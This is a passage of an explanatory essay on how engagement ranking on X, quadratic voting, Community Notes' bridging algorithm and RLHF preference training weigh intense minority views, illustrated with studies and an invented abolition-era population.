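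The penalty for anger has another drawback for people who report injustice. Meta predicts each user's reactions separately, so it may show a video of a police beating less often to a viewer who would be angry at the person who posted it, which spares the viewer and the poster an argument. But it may also show the video less often to a viewer who would be angry about the beating.

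## Engagement ranking on Twitter and X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. Outsiders have been able to study its ranking without leaked documents because the company has published parts of its ranking code and lets people choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The "For You" feed ranks posts by predicted engagement and includes posts by strangers. Researchers can therefore compare what the same person would see with and without the ranking, without the company's help.

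### How a hostile reply can raise a post's reach

Like Facebook, X predicts how likely each user is to like a post, reply to it, share it and so on. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

score = sum of (predicted chance of each action × weight of that action)

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the company kept the weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so often. In August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply or quote post (a repost with a comment) 5, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. Clicking "not interested" had a weight of −43 and reporting the post −234. Each second of predicted viewing time added 0.004, according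 to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a technical reading of the code.

The formula has no separate entry for hostile replies. The next table applies the August weights to an abolitionist post and three possible readers. The predictions are invented, and the scores leave out dozens of other actions.

| Reader | Like | Reply | Viewing time | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 20% | 1% | 20 seconds | 0% | 0.23 |
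| Opponent who likes to argue | 0% | 6% | 30 seconds | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| Opponent who avoids arguments | 0% | 1% | 5 seconds | 1% | −0.36 |

The post scores highest for the opponent who likes to argue, so it will probably appear higher in his feed than in the supporter's. If he replies, X may predict more replies from him to this kind of post in future. But "not interested" has such a large negative weight that it cancels the reply's contribution when its predicted chance is only about a ninth of the reply's. Opponents therefore raise a post's reach if they tend to argue with it and lower it if they tend to mark it "not interested".

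JOPR explains that the weights multiply predictions about one particular reader, and that rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all. An actual reply therefore does not add five points to the post's score for everyone. In a complaint count, by contrast, each message adds the same amount whoever reads the total.

There is good evidence that replies pushed unwelcome posts into people's feeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their basic values and compared these with the values expressed in posts from both of their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, but the ranking was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats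 More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, and the mismatch appeared in their replies.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, previously X's head of product, said the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same content. He said a recent fix, a "15x boost" to predicted replies to friends' posts, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published change seems to be smaller than 15x. JOPR found that when two users follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it. Bier gave no data on the improvement, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer had not noticed any in their own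 feed.

### Anger that readers did not ask for

Posts that attack political opponents get a lot of engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a 2021 study, found that posts about the other party drew especially many comments and angry reactions. This finding alone does not show that ranking makes feeds angrier, because people may choose to follow angry accounts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together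 in random order. The second set already reflected whom participants had chosen to follow, so any difference between the two sets came from the ranking.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and very slightly better about their own (0.08).

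Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Compared with the chronological feed, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06) but the political ones lower (−0.18). The algorithm therefore chose political tweets that people responded to more, even though they wanted to see them less. This is a serious problem for using engagement to measure preference intensity, because a person who writes a long reply probably cares about the issue but may not have wanted to see the post.

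Readers rated the tweets' anger and hostility, and they may have been quick to see hostility in the other side's tweets, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, rate them. The pattern was similar. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and most people don't answer a survey about every tweet they read. The comparison is still much stronger evidence about ranking than a correlation between anger and clicks.

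### Ranking by what readers say they want

Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative feed based on what people said they wanted, using the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The simulated feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own group fell, while hostility towards the other group stayed about the same. Compared with the engagement feed, the simulated feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either group.

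Ranking posts by readers' stated preferences could be worse for a moral minority than engagement ranking. Most readers start out opposed to the minority's message or uninterested in it, so the feed would show it mainly to people who already agree. Some others might have changed their minds if they had seen it.

The simulation could only choose from 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it had few polite tweets from the other side to offer, whereas a platform has millions of tweets to choose from. Another version broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other party, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. This version has a drawback for moral campaigners, because readers could reasonably mark a tweet that accuses slaveholders of cruelty as hostile, even if the accusation is accurate.

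### Which accounts gained

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used the same feeds to study accounts instead of individual tweets. Because the sample leaned left, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The other accounts that gained a lot from ranking were mainly provocative commentators and entertainment accounts, while the Associated Press and The New York Times were among those that lost the most.

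The ranked feed made right-leaning accounts more visible and left-leaning accounts less visible, whichever party the reader supported. To find out why, the researchers compared how many more or fewer participants saw each of 2,667 accounts in the ranked feed. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating tweets, meaning tweets that stir up controversy or conflict. They gained even more if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. He had done so for 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict. After allowing for these and other differences, leaning right no longer made an account more visible.

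Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts may have gained visibility because of how they behaved and who noticed them. That explains only half of the gap, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. The analysis is also correlational, so Musk might have replied to accounts because they were already becoming popular. In addition, an AI model labelled the agitating tweets with only moderate accuracy.

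Accounts that posted more about politics lost visibility, while those that posted more agitating tweets gained it. Accounts that did one often did the other, which makes the separate effects harder to estimate, but the pattern suggests that political content did not gain reach unless it also stirred up conflict. This is particularly relevant to small moral movements because a patient explanation of why slavery is wrong, for example, would probably have reached fewer people than an attack on a named slaveholder.

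### More activists in the feed, and a shift to the right

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports an experiment on whether ranking changes people's minds, which the evidence above doesn't show. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

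Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The table shows what share of those posts came from each kind of account.

| Source of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| All political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| All news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
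| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm clearly favoured activists over news outlets, but it did not clearly favour either side's activists. Liberal activists gained 3.2 percentage points and conservative activists 2.6. Relative to where they started, conservative activists gained slightly more (31% against 25%), but liberal activists still had more posts in the algorithmic feed.

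Much of the activists' prominence did not come from the algorithm. People had chosen to follow them, and activists probably post more often than most users. If we assume that activists ran 2% of accounts, their amplification ratio would be about 11 in the chronological feed and 14 in the algorithmic one.

Opinion moved in only one direction. The next table shows three of the survey results as the percentage of each group that gave the more conservative or pro-Russian answer.

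| Survey result | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

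People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on all three, and ended up close to those who had already been using it. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Its size is also uncertain, and for the Trump question the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 10 percentage points.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to whom people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. This may also explain why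 a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no change in political attitudes when it turned ranking off.

The difference could also come from the people being compared. Everyone in the "switching on" comparison had previously chosen the chronological feed, and this group was older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for those characteristics changed the results little, but the researchers could not rule out personality differences, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees.

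### Why equal reach did not mean equal persuasion

Liberal activists gained about as much space in the feed as conservative ones, but opinion did not become more liberal. The experiment suggests several reasons why the liberal activists' greater reach (how many people see a message, or how often) did not lead to persuasion (how far the message changes what people believe).

Across all accounts, not just activists', conservative posts gained 2.9 percentage points and liberal posts gained 1.0. Part of this gap came from the decline in posts from news outlets. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half of their share of the feed, but liberal outlets had a larger share to begin with, so they lost 4.8 points while conservative outlets lost 1.9.

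The two sides' activists also reached different people. The algorithm mostly showed readers more activists from their own side, so the extra liberal activists were seen largely by Democrats, who had less room to become more liberal. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the experiment led people to follow more conservative activists but had no significant effect on following liberal accounts.

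Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. This is compatible with the Milli study, in which people felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet. That feeling may fade within minutes, or the ranked feed may not have been different enough over seven weeks to change a long-standing dislike.

### What outsiders see of a moral minority

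Twitter's ranking could make a small moral movement more visible but was unlikely to show a representative sample of it. Suppose a fifth of the movement's posts are hostile, and ranking makes those posts twice as likely to appear as the calm ones. A third of what people see from the movement is then hostile, although none of its members have become angrier. Readers who know the movement only from their feeds may reasonably conclude that its members are unpleasant.

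Opponents can also spread the movement's message, as they could on Facebook, but usually in its least attractive form. Someone who quotes a reformer's post to mock it shows the post to their own followers with a hostile comment attached, and X has given predicted quote posts the same weight as replies. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues measured how much attention small movements get this way, so the importance of this effect is a guess based on the formula.

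The movement's politics may affect which opponents see it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's two feeds and found that ranking increased right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users, but reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. A right-leaning minority would therefore be more likely than a left-leaning one to reach people who disagree with it. Ranking also increased toxic posts by about 80% for left-leaning users, but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones.

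Bier's fix, which gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, could help with the hostility. But fewer strangers may then see a reformer's post, including some who might have been persuaded. JOPR reports that X's code does give newcomers some help, since it can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place in a feed.

Neither the Milli study nor the Gauthier experiment measured whether the views that gained visibility were right. Milli's participants rated the tone of tweets, and Gauthier's team measured whether opinions became more conservative, not whether they became better informed. Evidence that an algorithm favours angry posts is therefore a reason to distrust a post's reach as a guide to public opinion, but not a reason to dismiss what the angry people are saying.

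Both studies also describe the platform in 2023, and X has changed its ranking many times since. In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish it. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) suggests this could help detailed explanations, but points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well.

X made more changes within weeks. Mick, a user who analyzed the code released in December, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from about 43 in August to almost 56. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies to these posts do not count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because the public code does not include the final switch.

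The same release contains a rule, currently switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. X calls this measure "negativity". A campaign that asks its supporters to repost an appeal could easily exceed the limit, even if the appeal is calm.

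## Quadratic voting and Community Notes

Facebook gave strong reactions more weight partly because they kept people on the site. Political theorists had long asked whether strong feeling should count for more. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered a minority that cares intensely about a decision and a majority that barely cares. Under majority rule, the majority gets its way, even though its members would hardly mind losing.

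Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, describe the challenge as letting the minority win, but only if it really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. Dahl doubted that any rule could do this, partly because intensity is so hard to observe. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on his book, quotes him as writing: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". According to the notes, he thought democracy could not cope at all with two equal groups with strong, opposing beliefs, as in the American Civil War.

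Two later systems take opposite approaches to this problem. Quadratic voting lets people who care more cast more votes, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts, selects corrections that different camps agree on, regardless of how strongly any one camp supports them.

### Why the price rises

The economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting in 2012, building on methods from the 1970s for choosing public goods (Posner and Weyl, 2017, *Quadratic voting and the public good*). Each voter has a budget of credits to spread over many decisions. Casting n votes on one decision costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The second vote therefore adds 3 credits, the third 5 and the tenth 19.

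A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth. Suppose each vote is worth 2 credits to a voter for every point on a scale of how strongly they feel. For someone at strength 1, a vote is worth 2 credits, so they buy the first for 1 credit but not the second for 3. For someone at strength 8, a vote is worth 16 credits, so they buy the eighth for 15 but not the ninth for 17. Both end up with as many votes as their strength.

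More generally, let v be how much a voter cares, q the chance that one extra vote changes the result, and c what a credit is worth to the voter for other decisions. The voter wants to maximise

n × v × q − n² × c

which happens at n = vq/2c. If q and c are the same for everyone, the number of votes is proportional to v, and adding up votes is equivalent to adding up intensities. A flat price would not have this effect. At 5 credits a vote, the person at strength 1 would buy nothing, while the person at strength 8 would think every vote a bargain and spend the whole budget.

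The assumption about q is not quite right, because voters differ in their chance of changing the result, as Lalley and Weyl (2014) show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. They still prove that the side with the larger total intensity almost always wins once the electorate is large enough. Their proof covers a single decision in which people give up something of lasting value for votes. Casella and Sanchez note that there is no equivalent theory for credits spread over several decisions, which is the version a city or platform would be more likely to use.

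### Credits in the invented population

The next table gives 100 credits to each person in the invented population. The last row adds the 20 excluded people.

| Group | Strength | Votes each | Credits spent each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reformers | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 for |
| 15 defenders | 8 | 8 | 64 | 120 against |
| 80 mild opponents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 against |
| 20 excluded people, if admitted | 50 | 10 | 100 | 200 for |

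Reform loses by 50 votes to 200 without the 20 excluded people and wins by 250 to 200 with them. Each of them would like to cast 50 votes but would need 2,500 credits to do so, and the budget limits each person to 10 votes. Their total intensity of 1,000 therefore counts as only 200 votes. That is still enough for reform to win, but with 15 excluded people the vote would be tied.

Defenders of the status quo gain from the same rule. If the 80 mild opponents came to mildly favour reform, it would have 85 supporters and 15 opponents but would win by only 130 votes to 120. If the defenders' strength of feeling were 9 instead of 8, the 15 would outvote the 85. Slaveholders who felt strongly about their property could easily have bought votes under this system.

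These results depend on three assumptions.

The first is that everyone has equal credits. Equal budgets stop rich people from buying more votes, but they also hide differences in how much people have at stake overall. In Casella and Sanchez's model, a person's votes on an issue depend on how much they care about it compared with the other issues. Someone who cares desperately about every issue therefore casts the same votes as someone who cares slightly about every issue. Credits show each person's priorities, but they don't show whether one person's rating of 10 is as strong a feeling as another's.

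The second is that people spend honestly, which they will do only if they can use saved credits on something else they want. If the vote covers a single issue and unused credits expire, the mild opponents have no reason to save any. Each of them would then cast 10 votes, like everybody else, and reform would lose by 250 to 950 even with the excluded people voting, the same proportions as in a headcount.

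The third is that nobody colludes. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes a voter who has four coins, enough to buy two votes. If she secretly gives one coin each to four people who don't care about the issue, they can cast four votes for her. If the reformers tried this with the 80 mild opponents, each reformer would give one credit to each of 16 opponents and buy nine votes with the remaining 84. Reform would then have 45 votes from its own supporters and 80 from its recruits, beating the defenders' 120, although nobody had changed their mind. The defenders could do the same, and they have more credits to spare. Either way, the vote would partly measure organisation, as petition drives did.

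### A test on California propositions

To test quadratic voting on real political questions, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online in May 2016 and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, made police report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, lengthened teachers' wait for tenure, and required a public vote on very large infrastructure projects.

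Participants first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important each was to them. About half then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast one vote on each of the four propositions, or choose fewer and cast three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. Under exact quadratic voting, four credits split equally would give weights of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2, so the simplification was close. The other half used *storable votes*, with one ordinary vote on each proposition and a bonus vote to use on any of them. To encourage careful choices, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

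Neither system changed the result of any proposition. The immigration measure came closest, losing by 136 to 130 in an ordinary vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 in a quadratic one. One result per proposition is very little evidence, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each half of the sample and reran the votes. They scored each voting system by the points on the winning side of each proposition. A score of 0% matches the average result of deciding by coin toss, and a score of 100% means the side with more points always wins.

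| Average across simulations | Quadratic voting | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one minority victory | 30% | 35% |
| Score under ordinary majority voting | 94% | 71% |
| Score under the new system | 98% | 85% |
| Lower welfare than majority voting, when a minority won | 31% | 11% |

Minorities won fairly often, and the average effect on welfare was positive. But in nearly a third of the quadratic simulations where a minority won, people were worse off by this measure, and none of the differences in average score were statistically significant. Storable votes appear to offer a larger improvement mainly because that half of the sample happened to have more room for improvement. When the researchers combined the two halves, quadratic voting scored 97%, storable votes 94% and majority voting 89%, and the two new systems reduced welfare about equally often.

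Participants also concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though it was the best choice for only 24%. Everyone had 100 points regardless of how much they had at stake, so the test measures only how well each system reflected people's own priorities. Undocumented immigrants, the people most affected by the immigration measure, could not have voted on it in November.

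### Paying with money

Under the original proposal, people would buy votes with money. In *Voting Squared* (2015), Posner and Weyl argued for using quadratic voting in politics. They said that existing protections for intense minorities, such as supermajority rules and rights enforced by judges, tend to cause gridlock or corruption.

Critics make two main ethical objections. The first is that money does not measure welfare, even if the aim is the greatest total welfare. A rich person may spend $10,000 on a minor preference, while a poor person cannot raise $100 for something vital. Converting dollars into welfare requires a judgment about how much a dollar matters to each person, which spending data cannot settle. The harm is limited if opinion on an issue is unrelated to wealth, because both sides then include rich and poor. If the rich are mostly on one side, majority rule may do better.

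The other objection is about legitimacy. People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result, and "the other side had more money" is a bad reason, even if the richer side did care more.

Supporters reply that the rising price of each extra vote limits what wealth can buy, since someone with 100 times as much to spend gets only 10 times as many votes. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because ten such rich people could still outvote 99 poorer ones who cared exactly as much. Supporters also note that the government can return the money to all voters in equal shares, and that wealth already buys political influence. Britain's West India interest, for example, obtained £20 million without quadratic voting.

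Replacing money with equal credits is a much better answer to both objections. It is essential in the case of slavery, because enslaved people generally could not legally own property. If the 20 excluded people could vote but had no money, they would buy no votes, and reform would lose by 50 to 200 as before. However, *Impartiality and democracy* objects to political exchange more broadly, and it includes vote credits because they mimic some of the properties of money.

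### How X selects notes

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Until February 2022, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters. Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side, so Twitter replaced this rule with what it called a bridging algorithm, which requires support from people who have tended to disagree in the past.

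Nobody tells the system who disagrees with whom. It works this out from the ratings, which it scores as 1, 0.5 or 0, by fitting this equation:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's position)

Positions are points on a line, with zero in the middle. Two people who rate the same notes alike get similar positions. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. X's main test uses only a note's general appeal, the part of its ratings that viewpoint doesn't explain. X shows the note if this number is at least 0.40 (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*). The fitting procedure also penalises general appeal more heavily than positions, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can.

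Suppose everyone in one camp (position +1) rates a note helpful. In the other camp (position −1), some rate it helpful and the rest rate it not helpful. The next table is for a baseline of 0.3, equally generous raters and no penalties.

| Opponents who rate the note helpful | Note's position | General appeal | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes, just |
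| 100% | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |

The size of the camps does not affect these figures. With a thousand more supporters, the note's general appeal would still be 0.2 if no opponent found it helpful. Raters also cannot express a feeling stronger than "helpful", and each can rate a note only once, so a determined group cannot gain influence by casting extra votes, as it can under quadratic voting.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the rule change. A score for how neatly contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of hostile interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%, and fewer notes received any verdict. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, at 28.8 on average against 15.5, but with only 80 notes from each period the difference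 could easily be chance. The platform was also growing and changing in other ways, so the new rule may not have caused all of these changes.

### Community Notes in 2026

X still uses the core rule but has added to it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes additional models for particular topics and groups of users, a minimum number of helpful ratings, and a check that rejects notes whose position is 0.5 or more from the centre. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X began piloting a new way of combining ratings, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar requirement for agreement between people who normally disagree, but according to the same comment, Meta has not published its algorithm.

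AI now writes many of the notes. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight bots had written half of the visible notes in early May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, reports that a single AI system wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

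Most notes are never published. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at about 11% in data from June 2026, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that it had been broadly declining since May 2024. Some notes get too few ratings, since a note effectively needs about ten to be shown. Others fail because the subject is divisive. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examined 1.9 million notes alongside data on political positions in 13 countries, and attributed the shortage of corrections on polarising content to the system's design.

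Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes this happening to her own AI note writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe got a very hostile reception. More than a hundred notes addressed a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. When she checked, about 2% of them had been rated helpful.

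X also rewards writers for avoiding such subjects. It lets AI writers submit more notes if their notes succeed more often, and DiResta's bot began writing about health partly to increase its output. The AI system that Miller and colleagues describe screens out drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful. It can also delete a note after as few as three ratings if success seems very unlikely, which leaves opponents little time to change their minds.

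### Pressure on dissenting raters

The agreement rule works only if people in the smaller camp give their honest opinions. In September 2022 the platform began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the final verdict on each note. Newcomers now need a minimum score to write notes. Writers can lose the right to submit notes if three of their last five were judged not helpful.

Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that its remaining members moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues think dissenters were adapting their ratings to the verdict they expected.

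Some of these people may instead have become fairer judges, and the notes themselves may have become less partisan. The ratings alone can't show whether raters were persuaded or censored themselves. This also makes the more encouraging results from Bertani and colleagues harder to interpret. But their data ends in September 2022, so the scoring of contributors can explain little of the change they found. If minority raters do hide their opinions, the system will report agreement between camps that still disagree.

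### Abolitionist arguments under an agreement rule

X uses Community Notes to add context to posts, not to settle moral questions. But designers could apply similar rules to moral arguments, and researchers have proposed ranking whole feeds by agreement across camps.

Suppose everyone in the invented population rated an abolitionist pamphlet, and the model placed the five reformers in one camp and the other 95 people in the opposite one. Under the assumptions in the table above, the pamphlet would stay hidden until 38 of the 95 found it helpful. With the reformers, that makes 43 supporters out of 100, which is less than a majority. A complaint count works very differently, because the reformers could take the lead by writing ten times each.

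Persuading 38 people once would not be enough. The model estimates raters' positions from their ratings, so it would gradually place opponents who kept approving of abolitionist pamphlets on the reformers' side. The next pamphlet would then need approval from new opponents.

Arguments that already appealed to both camps would have done much better. Many northerners who rejected abolition signed petitions against the gag rule, so a pamphlet defending the right to petition could probably have passed among northern raters in 1837, while one calling slavery a sin probably could not. Abolitionists might have reached more readers by writing mostly about free speech, but they would then have said less about the enslaved.

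The same rule would have held back intense but mistaken campaigns. The Parents Television Council's million members could send the FCC almost all of its indecency complaints, but under this rule their approval of one another's claims would count for little unless people outside the group agreed. Quadratic voting doesn't protect against such campaigns, because sincere but misinformed people buy as many votes as sincere and well-informed ones. Agreement rules have weaknesses too. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups of raters manipulated which notes appeared.

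Defences of slavery would have faced the same obstacle. If all 95 opponents of reform approved of a proslavery pamphlet and the five reformers did not, its general appeal would also be 0.2, provided the model classified the five as a separate camp. Neither side's pamphlet would appear, but this equal treatment would still favour the proslavery side, because slavery would continue in the meantime.

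Much also depends on which disagreement the model detects. X places everyone on a single line, which mostly follows left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two dimensions, they found a second division that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most along it. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may just have been less helpful.

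American slavery would have posed this problem acutely, because both major parties had northern and southern wings. If the model's line had separated Whigs from Democrats, a pamphlet that northerners of both parties liked and southerners of both parties hated would have had a position near zero. Its position could not then have explained the disagreement, so its general appeal would have depended on its average rating, which is close to a headcount. With enough northern raters, the pamphlet could have been shown even if it persuaded no southerners.

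Admitting the 20 excluded people would change very little under an agreement rule, unless it also changed how the model divided people into camps. They would join the five reformers in approving of the pamphlet, and its general appeal would stay at 0.2. Their votes are enough to carry reform under quadratic voting, but under the agreement rule the pamphlet would still need the approval of 38 of the 95 people who oppose it.

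## Training language models on pairwise preferences

Companies that build chatbots also ask large numbers of people to rate text, but they use the ratings to change what a language model writes, whereas Community Notes uses them to decide which notes to show. The most common rating is a pairwise comparison, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters usually don't record how much better it is, so someone who was appalled by the other answer and someone who found it slightly wordy leave the same record.

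### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair.

Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. The gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, which is necessary because people can compare only a tiny share of possible answers.

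In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

new chance of an answer ∝ original chance × e^(s × reward)

where s is how hard the training pushes. Suppose the model originally gave answers A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by just 0.0265. The model will give A 57% of the time if s is 10, and 93% of the time if s is 100. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects.

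### How training compresses strong feeling

Researchers usually describe people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to each user separately. Every answer gives a user some benefit between 0 and 1, and

chance of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (benefit of x − benefit of y)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals 50% when both answers are equally good for the user and approaches 100% as the gap grows. The number β sets how reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more.

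Strong feeling affects the data only because people who care more choose more consistently. This effect soon levels off, since someone who already picks one option 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often.

Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A by 0.05 and 10% prefer answer B by 1, and that the answer they like less gives them no benefit. The average benefit is 0.045 for A (0.9 × 0.05) and 0.1 for B (0.1 × 1), so B is 2.2 times as good on average. With β = 5, each mild supporter of A picks it 56.2% of the time, while each keen supporter of B picks A only 0.7% of the time. A's share of all comparisons is therefore

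0.9 × 56.2% + 0.1 × 0.7% = 50.7%

and A wins. The keen users care 20 times as much as the mild ones, but their choices differ from a coin toss by only about 8 times as much (49.3 points against 6.2).

The result depends on β.

| β | Mild users who pick A | Keen users who pick B | A's share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 99.3% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 73.1% | nearly 100% | 65.8% |
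| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 90% |

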